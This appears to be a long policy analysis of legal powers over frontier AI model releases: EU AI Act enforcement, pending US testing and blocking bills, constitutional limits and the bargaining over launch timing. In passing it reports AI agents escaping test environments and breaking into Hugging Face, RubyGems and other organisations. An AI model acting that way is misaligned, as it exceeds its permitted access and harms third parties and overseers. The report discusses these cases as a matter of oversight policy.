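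The guidelines' treatment of updates may also narrow the gap. They count further development by the same company after the pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer has already launched a model in Europe and is about to release a more capable version trained from the same base, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market. The gap is therefore widest for a model from a new pre-training run that nobody in Europe has used.

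Even for that model, the Commission could argue that its powers apply in the last days before release. A finished model with a launch date is arguably no longer in "research, development or prototyping", and a request to restrict its supply could cover the first sale. No EU court seems to have ruled on any of these readings.

### A serious finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a signatory of the code plans to launch a hosted model in Europe on 15 March 2027. The model comes from a new pre-training run, and the developer notified the Commission months earlier. On 1 March, the developer's outside evaluators report that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen.

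The developer has no clear duty to tell the AI Office that day. A worrying test result isn't a serious incident, since the model hasn't harmed anyone. But under the code, the developer must now decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it decides the risk is too high, it has to fix the model or hold it back, which will probably delay the launch. Suppose it instead adds a filter over the next two days, declares the risk acceptable and keeps the launch date.

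On 3 March an employee reports the finding through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Officials can phone the developer that afternoon and start a structured dialogue. They can also send an information request with a deadline such as 10 March. The developer might reply that the Act doesn't cover the model yet, but that would be risky because the regulator will have full powers over the model five days later.

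An evaluation would be very hard to finish in time. The AI Office has to consult the Board and give the developer time to provide access, and the experts then need days or weeks to test the model.

Before restricting a model, the Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. This right comes from the EU's general law on product checks, which the Act applies here. If the Commission sent its proposed restriction on Thursday 4 March, the period would end on 18 March, three days after the launch. The Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards when a danger to health or safety is urgent, and this finding would very likely qualify. The developer could still dispute whether the Act applied to an unreleased model.

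That dispute ends on 15 March, when the model goes on sale and the AI Office receives the developer's report or an interim version of it. If officials had spent the previous two weeks collecting the evaluators' evidence, they could request an urgent restriction that day, and the developer could cut off European customers within hours. If nobody had tipped them off, they would first learn of the finding from the report. With an open-weight model, even a same-day request might come too late.

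### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

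Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first, sent to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

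The documents appear to be binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, and for AI systems under this Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can't give a false answer. But Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, does not treat simple requests separately. It requires that the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

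In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to the Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, which fits its theory that the Act applies to an escape with effects in Europe.

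Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the case would be based on a failure to assess risk during internal research. This is a better argument than the theory about escapes, because both companies sell systemic-risk models in Europe and must assess the risks of those models. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates the replies to 24 November. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or requested a restriction under the Act by early December.

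The dates could also make it harder for the Commission to impose fines. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, and Anthropic's breaches went back to April. The duties in Article 55 already applied then, but the power to fine began on 2 August. The companies would surely object to a fine for earlier conduct, so the Commission could focus on any failures that continued after that date.

In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file a report the Act required. If the Act did require a report, at least one of its duties applied to a test, which Scannell and the four lawmakers deny.

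Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act. But he told Soares that it has limits, because a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and moved on to a different one. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Article 93 would allow that kind of measure for a model within its scope, after an evaluation.

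The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

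### Access to American models, and launches that skip Europe

The US government had restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiation before it could test the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. ENISA had to negotiate because Article 92 gives the right to demand a model to the AI Office, not to ENISA.

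The AI Office could demand access only to a model within the Act's scope, and Claude Mythos 5.1 had not been launched in Europe, which would have brought it within scope. Even if a model were on sale in Europe, a US export order could prohibit the developer from giving the access that EU law required, the same conflict it could face under a British statute. The fine for refusing the Commission access is up to 3% of turnover, which might well cost the developer less than breaking US law.

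Developers have also chosen to keep products out of the EU. Google excluded the EU when it expanded its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023, and launched it there two months later after talks with the Irish data protection regulator. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both disputes were mainly about personal data and came before the AI Act's duties on models applied, so they are weak evidence of what the Act will do.

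They do show that a large developer will sometimes delay or give up a European launch rather than settle a legal question first. A model that isn't released in Europe can still affect people there. Hugging Face had customers in the EU when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and at least one of the models involved had never been on sale anywhere.

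## US bills that would give test findings legal force

No federal law requires a developer to let the US government test a model before release, to wait for the results or to act on them. Several bills before Congress would create at least one of these duties. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, would generally impose all three. Congress has passed none of these bills, and they all expire on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

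### Sixty days with the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Commerce Department would work with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials to write regulations for covered models. Those regulations would probably define how capable a model must be to be covered.

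A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, the company's own safety tests and its deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The voluntary review in the June executive order covers only cyber capabilities.

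The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government didn't complete the review in time.

Suppose Congress passes the bill, Commerce finishes its regulations, and a developer submits a finished model on 1 March 2028. The first 30 days end on 31 March. If the NSA reports on 20 March that it has no recommendations, the developer can presumably launch that week.

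Now suppose the NSA extends the review to 30 April. On 20 April it reports that the model gives novices real help with a chemical weapon, and it recommends retraining. The developer finishes retraining on 18 May, 78 days after submission. At the earlier examples' invented figure of $5 million a day, the wait costs $390 million. The wait can run 18 days past the 60-day limit because that limit covers the government's review, not the developer's repairs.

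If the NSA is still testing when 30 April ends, the developer can launch on 1 May, even if the testers already have a worrying partial result. If the agency expected to run out of time, it would have good reason to send broad, cautious recommendations on day 59, and these could be very demanding.

Retraining might count as a substantial modification, which would send the model back to the NSA for another 30 to 60 days. The regulations would need an exception for changes the NSA had asked for. They would also have to account for how often developers release models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later, so a full 60-day review of the second model would have taken up most of that time.

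MeriTalk mentions no way to appeal a recommendation. Companies might still be able to challenge one under general administrative law, which usually lets them sue over an agency's final decisions. Government lawyers could argue that a recommendation isn't a final decision, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), where a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion had a legal effect on another agency. A recommendation that a company must follow before selling its product seems at least as final as that opinion.

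### Access without a veto

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a milder bill. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a developer to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. But the NSA would return only "voluntary security guidance", and a developer that had given access on time could launch on day 21 without following any of it.

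The bill covers models that show, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board inside NIST would determine which capabilities meet that description. A developer could contest whether its model belongs on a public registry of such models, which is the closest thing to an appeal in the bill.

Its penalty is at least $100,000 a day. On the earlier figures, a developer that skipped the 21 days would earn $105 million and might owe as little as $2.1 million. It might owe nothing, because the attorney general must first send a notice and give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. If the notice came ten days after launch, the developer could sell the model for 17 days, earn $85 million, then withdraw it and apparently avoid the penalty.

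Warner has pushed harder for another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would set up an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. According to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill itself.

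A stricter bill, introduced in 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

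### Drafts that would let the government block a model

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The draft would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court.

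The negotiators were Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not agreed on how strong the blocking power should be or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected a bill as early as mid-September, but the senators don't appear to have introduced one by early December.

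A House plan from late November would rely on corrective orders, which direct a company to fix a particular problem. Such an order is easier to defend than a ban because it leaves the developer a way to keep selling. But it could delay a launch just as long if the developer could not release the model until officials accepted the fix. The deadline for officials to accept the fix would matter as much as the deadline for the original test.

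The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could suspend or restrict development and internal use as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It could therefore apply to an unreleased model like the one involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, a case where the EU's powers are in doubt.

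The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a government test before release. The largest developers would hire licensed private auditors, and each developer would publish a report on a new model by the day it launched. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but criticizes the bill because the government could "still only act on large events". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, as does California's SB 53 (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*). Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so they would keep growing while a developer stayed in breach.

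The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), that draft also relied on published frameworks and private audits, which the largest developers would undergo twice a year.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

Both companies have asked Congress for binding rules, but they disagree on whether the government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 calls for compulsory testing by CAISI before release, but it would not let CAISI block the model, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline.

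In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary, Khan (2026) argues that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. That is a serious limit for such a small office. She also notes that the blueprint never defines the "severe risk" that triggers many of its duties, and that CAISI would develop its test methods together with the companies it tests. She is most concerned that Congress could cancel the state laws immediately, while a working federal testing system might take years to build.

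Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, but only through a court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. In the policy framework behind the draft, the rules cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion.

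Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Chemical weapons aren't on that list, so the finding in the 2028 example might not be enough.

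No other federal agency could suspend the model. A final text would need to make clear whether that restriction also covered Commerce's own export powers. If it did, Commerce could not repeat the June order against Fable 5 without first persuading a judge. Anthropic has an interest in that outcome, as do other developers.

| Question | American AI Security Act | Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
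|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Covered models, under Commerce rules | Models that perform well at seriously risky tasks | The most advanced models | Very large models from the biggest developers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Must the developer give testers access? | Yes, to the NSA | Yes, to the NSA, including weights | Still in dispute in September | Yes, to registered outside evaluators | Yes, to private auditors, for the largest developers |
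| How long is the wait? | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | 21 days | None reported | None reported | None |
| Who decides, and by what standard? | The NSA, through recommendations on cyber and weapons risks | The developer, after voluntary guidance | The government, if it judges a model unsafe | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, for large near-term risks | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
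| What if the government is late? | The developer can release | The developer can release after 21 days | None reported | The model stays available until a judge acts | There is no government review to finish |
| Is there an appeal? | None reported, though general law may allow a lawsuit | Only over registration | Yes, in federal court | Commerce must win in court first | General law may allow a lawsuit |

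### The case against a compulsory wait

Opponents object first to the delay. A 60-day review would hold up useful products along with dangerous ones, including models that hospitals need to find flaws in their software. Gottheimer replied at his bill's launch that it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The bill limits the review to 60 days, which largely answers the objection for a model that passes. But as the 2028 example shows, a model with a serious flaw could wait much longer, and supporters can reasonably say that the test is meant to hold back such models.

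Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the White House has argued that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China. The strength of that argument depends on what developers would have to stop doing during the wait. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could apparently keep training its next model and using the current one internally, so the country would lose two months of sales and adoption but not of research. The lost sales would still matter, because revenue pays for research.

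Warner's bill raises a separate worry about China, because handing over the weights creates a second copy that spies could steal. The NSA has lost secrets before, though supporters would say it is used to guarding them. In 2017 a group published hacking tools apparently stolen from the agency, and within weeks attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Testing on the developer's own secure servers would reduce this risk, but Warner's bill calls for handing over the weights.

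Compulsory testing may also favour large firms, which can pay for lawyers and security staff and withstand a two-month wait. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Anthropic's draft addresses this by exempting smaller companies. But a rule based on revenue would miss a small company that built a dangerous model, which could happen more easily as training gets cheaper. A rule based on what the model can do, like Warner's, would cover that company but impose the same costs on it as on Google. Congress could keep the test and pay for it, which would reduce the company's costs but not the wait.

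The 2026 disputes between Anthropic and the administration make political misuse a realistic concern. An administration that dislikes a company could use NSA recommendations to hold back its model, perhaps citing classified reasons. It could also favour a friendly company by letting the review lapse. Officials have already stopped one model without published evidence or a hearing, so supporters can argue that a law with a clear standard would be an improvement. That argument is only partly convincing, because officials would keep their existing powers. Of these proposals, Anthropic's draft deals with the problem best, because it would bar other agencies from acting and make Commerce prove its case to a judge.

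### Is a ban on release a prior restraint?

Under the First Amendment, US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security. If releasing a model is speech, courts would strongly presume that a ban on release is unconstitutional.

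Whether releasing a model counts as speech probably depends on how the developer releases it. A developer that publishes its weights can point to *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is harder to make for weights, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. But researchers study and modify published weights, and a ban would stop them from sharing their work.

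A hosted model gives its users text, which looks more like speech, and Americans generally have a right to receive information as well as express it. It is less clear that anyone is speaking when a model produces an answer no person chose. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, early in the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

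Even if releasing a model is speech, the government could argue that it is regulating what the model does. The best precedent for this argument is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. This reasoning fits well with a model that breaks into computers on its own.

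The argument is weaker for biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is the information a user reads. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups as a restriction based on the content of speech, which courts review much more strictly. The Court still upheld the ban, citing national security. In 1979, a federal judge also barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

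Courts would probably accept a short delay in a hosted model's release so that it can be tested, especially when the concern is hacking. They would scrutinize an indefinite ban much more closely, because most of what a model writes is harmless and lawful. The government would have to explain why a filter wouldn't be enough, and it would have the most trouble defending a ban on publishing weights.

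### What process a blocking order would need

A law that requires permission before speech can be struck down because of its procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor has the burden of proof, and that the court must decide promptly. The Court has since relaxed these rules for permits that don't depend on content, such as permits to use a park, so the rules might not apply to a test of a model's hacking ability.

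If they do apply, Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting them, because Commerce would have to go to court and prove its case. The Senate negotiators' draft would apparently let the government block a release first and leave the company to sue. The American AI Security Act sets a deadline for the review, but a developer that rejects the recommendations would have to file the lawsuit itself. The bill also lets the developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. Safety advocates may see this as a loophole, but it would help the bill in court, because judges have objected to licensing systems that let officials delay indefinitely.

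Apart from any free-speech claim, a developer has a right under the Fifth Amendment not to have its property taken without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. In the closest precedent, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to rebut it before losing its property, but did not require officials to hand over classified evidence.

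In the 2028 example, this would mean the NSA could keep its most sensitive tests secret but should tell the developer roughly what the model did and let the developer respond. In a real emergency, courts let officials act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. A bill could do the same by letting a blocking order last, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. The government could then stop an urgent danger but would have to show its evidence to keep the ban in place longer.

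### Where the bills stand after the November elections

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Before two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Cruz blocked quick passage on 29 September; Warner says he will keep pushing it |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner has introduced it; no recorded vote |
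| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Before the Senate since 2025; no floor vote |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Apparently no introduced bill |
| House plan for corrective orders | A proposal from late November |
| FRONTIER Act | Before two House committees since July; no floor vote |
| Great American AI Act | Its sponsors split it into separate bills, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September |
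| Anthropic's draft | A private draft; no known sponsor |

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package that could get a House vote in December. With less than a month left in the year, passage before it ends looks very unlikely. Crowell & Moring note that the outgoing Congress may move to restrict exports of AI chips.

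Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Cruz and Thune will then lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Warner may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee. The public also seems to want action. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

A testing law would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and two-thirds majorities in both chambers if President Trump vetoed it. Trump has favoured self-policing by the industry. Sponsors could try to attach a testing requirement to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Congress used the defence bill in 2024 to write into law the NSA's AI Security Center, the office that would receive models under Warner's bill.

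Some members of Congress have proposed going beyond testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Because that order would come after the harm, it wouldn't give pre-release test findings legal force.

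Disclosure, incident reports and private audits have the best chance of passing. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already support. Compulsory government testing is less certain, although OpenAI's support for it should help. A power to block a model's release faces the most resistance, because its supporters would have to settle who holds it, what evidence that official needs and when a judge gets involved. They would then have to persuade a president who has promised not to hold the industry back.

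## How legal powers shape bargaining over a release

A legal power can affect a release without anyone using it, as long as the developer believes someone might. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks because US officials asked it to. No law required the delay, but the Commerce Department had just used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market, so OpenAI had to consider what officials might do if it refused.

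### Which powers exist, and who has used them

The table covers the laws and voluntary arrangements in place in early December 2026, plus New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January.

| Jurisdiction and instrument | Compulsory access? | Waiting duty? | Power to require changes? | Blocking power? | Sanction | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI testing agreements | Apparently not | Apparently not | No | No | None known | Yes, for testing since 2024 |
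| US: review under Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No | No | None | Probably; Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the closest known case |
| US: export controls | No | Only until Commerce grants a licence | Not directly, though Commerce can bargain for them | Yes, over transfers abroad or to foreign nationals; lawyers dispute whether hosted access counts | Fines, prison for wilful violations, loss of export rights | Yes, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
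| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York | No known penalty |
| UK: AISI testing | No | No | No | No | None | Yes, for testing by agreement |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models within its scope | No | Yes, after an evaluation | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests only |

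The US, the UK and the EU don't require developers to wait for a government's test results before releasing a model, so developers and governments have to negotiate the timing of every launch. The EU has the widest powers, but the US government is the only one known to have stopped a frontier model, and it used a law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### What each side can offer or withhold

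Government testers have knowledge that a developer can't get by hiring biologists and hackers, such as what an intelligence agency knows about a foreign weapons programme. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the American AI Security Act, argued in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

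That advantage fades if the tests fall behind the models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours.

Governments are also large customers. Lisa Falzone, president of the security company Athena Security, told TechTarget that even a voluntary federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement". Officials can also publish a bad result, but CAISI gave up most of that influence when it stopped releasing its assessments. Congress can summon executives and demand documents, and Lau and colleagues are tracking promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies.

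The developer controls the model and nearly all the information about it. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and which version it plans to sell. It can give testers a version without safeguards, or only the one customers will get. It sets the launch date, so it can hand over the model too late for a thorough test. It also chooses where to launch. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and AISI did not get it.

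Some limits on access have good reasons. Hurel and colleagues, writing about private evaluators, list model theft, accidental exposure and stolen login details among the risks of giving outsiders access. They describe a market in which developers restrict access because of these risks, leaving evaluators without the information they need. From outside, it is very hard to tell whether a company that refuses access is protecting its model or avoiding a bad result.

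### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. He said it was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, a person familiar with the matter told The Information. The White House's cyber and science offices made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, though it may not have been, since an official also claimed that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its June models.

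OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was delaying the full public launch at the government's request, Reuters reported. Fortune (2026) notes that the company described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

In a less friendly account from Tom's Hardware, sources claim that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval from government agencies. Lutnick had signed the order against Fable 5 less than two weeks earlier. No US statute requires such approval, so if the account is accurate, Lutnick was asking OpenAI to act as if it needed a licence. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited by DW, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

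Altman's reasoning shows how each side in a negotiation compares the deal on offer with what it expects to happen without one. Before 12 June, a developer that turned officials down could expect to annoy them and perhaps get some bad press. After that date, it also had to expect a sudden order like the one against Fable 5.

The European Commission has broader powers over models on its market, but they give it less leverage when time is short. It normally has to evaluate a model and hear the developer before restricting it, and it has never restricted a model under the AI Act. Developers can expect weeks of warning, so they have less reason to concede early. British ministers can offer AISI's expertise but cannot threaten a comparable order.

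A threat also works only if its targets believe they will be spared if they cooperate. Writing about military threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "stop or I shoot" works only on someone who thinks that stopping will prevent the shot. Commerce weakened its threat by suspending Fable 5 even though government testers had examined the model before launch. Letting GPT-5.6 go ahead after two weeks probably restored some of the threat's force.

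### When waiting pays

A simple calculation shows how a developer might weigh a request to wait. It is illustrative, and the probabilities are invented.

Suppose a government review would delay a launch by *d* days. If the developer launches without waiting, there is a probability *p* that officials later suspend the model for *s* days. If it waits, that probability falls to *q*. Counting only lost days of sales, launching at once costs *p* × *s* days on average, while waiting costs *d* + *q* × *s*. Waiting therefore pays if

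*d* < (*p* − *q*) × *s*

The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If *s* = 18, a 30-day delay always loses more sales than it saves. Even if waiting cut the chance of suspension from 100% to zero, the developer would lose 30 days of sales to save 18.

A short delay can leave the developer better off. With *d* = 5, *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, waiting saves 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 expected days of suspension. That exceeds the five-day delay by 0.4 days, worth $2 million at the invented figure of $5 million a day from the earlier examples. The gain is small enough that a slightly different guess about *p* could turn it into a loss.

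A 30-day government review delays a launch only by the time it adds to the developer's own schedule. If the developer needs 25 more days for its own tests and the government tests the model alongside them, the delay, *d*, is 5 days. Officials running the voluntary review have asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which reduces the overlap and lengthens the delay.

Counting only lost days of sales also leaves out other losses. Customers who suddenly lose a model may switch to a competitor for good, and a rival may launch during the delay. Suppose each suspension costs another 20 days of sales in lost customers, and a rival's launch adds 3 days to the cost of waiting. The five-day delay then costs 8 days of sales and saves 0.3 × 38 = 11.4, so the developer gains 3.4. A 30-day delay would cost 33 days, and at the same probabilities the developer would gain only if a suspension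 cost more than 110 days of sales.

Reputation can be a reason to wait or to release. Falzone's point about procurement favours waiting, but a company that waits for every review may look slow to its investors. A rival's launch hurts more when the race is close. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

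The calculation covers only the developer's own potential losses. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, nearly all of the harm falls on other people, so a developer that follows the calculation correctly will still delay a release less often than the public would want.

### What the 2026 cases suggest

The Fable 5 case shows that *q* is not zero, since the American and British governments had both tested the model before launch, but one case can't show how large *q* is. The known cases also don't show that testing lowers the risk at all. Both models that Commerce suspended had gone through government testing, while Meta had no testing agreement for almost two years and apparently never received a suspension order.

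Submitting a model for testing is different from delaying its release, though. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to delay and the company declined, while OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 and avoided a suspension. These two cases are weak evidence, and the account of one is disputed, but they are consistent with the idea that officials mainly wanted control over the release date.

OpenAI's choice is hard to explain if it expected an 18-day suspension (*s* = 18). Waiting 13 days between the limited preview and the public launch was then worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a suspension by more than 72 percentage points. Lutnick's reported call might have justified such a pessimistic view. But on 26 June nobody outside the government knew that Fable 5 would be back within days. If OpenAI feared a 60-day suspension, a cut of about 22 points would have been enough. Its partners could also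 use GPT-5.6 during the wait, so the company didn't lose 13 full days of sales.

Large penalties would change the result more reliably than a vague fear of suspension. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that under Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could owe $20 million a day. That is four times the daily revenue in the invented example, so the company would lose money every day it defied the order.

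### Should testing be voluntary or compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it gives governments better information sooner. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that the approach lets officials gather intelligence on new capabilities "without slowing down innovation". George Ng of GGWP, which makes content moderation software, likes its flexibility because nobody yet knows exactly which capabilities deserve a review.

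The 2025 tests support the claim about candour. OpenAI gave AISI internal policy guidance and unreleased safeguards, and Anthropic gave testers the scores its classifiers assigned to each attack. A statute could order a company to hand over a model, but its drafters might not think to require those scores. A company that fears a ban also has a reason to disclose only what it is asked for.

Critics reply that a company that chooses what to share can leave things out. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), AI companies can limit private evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Government testers in the US and the UK have no stronger legal right to a model than private evaluators do. The Mythos 5.1 dispute is an imperfect example of a company withholding access, though, because the White House probably played a part in keeping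 that model from AISI.

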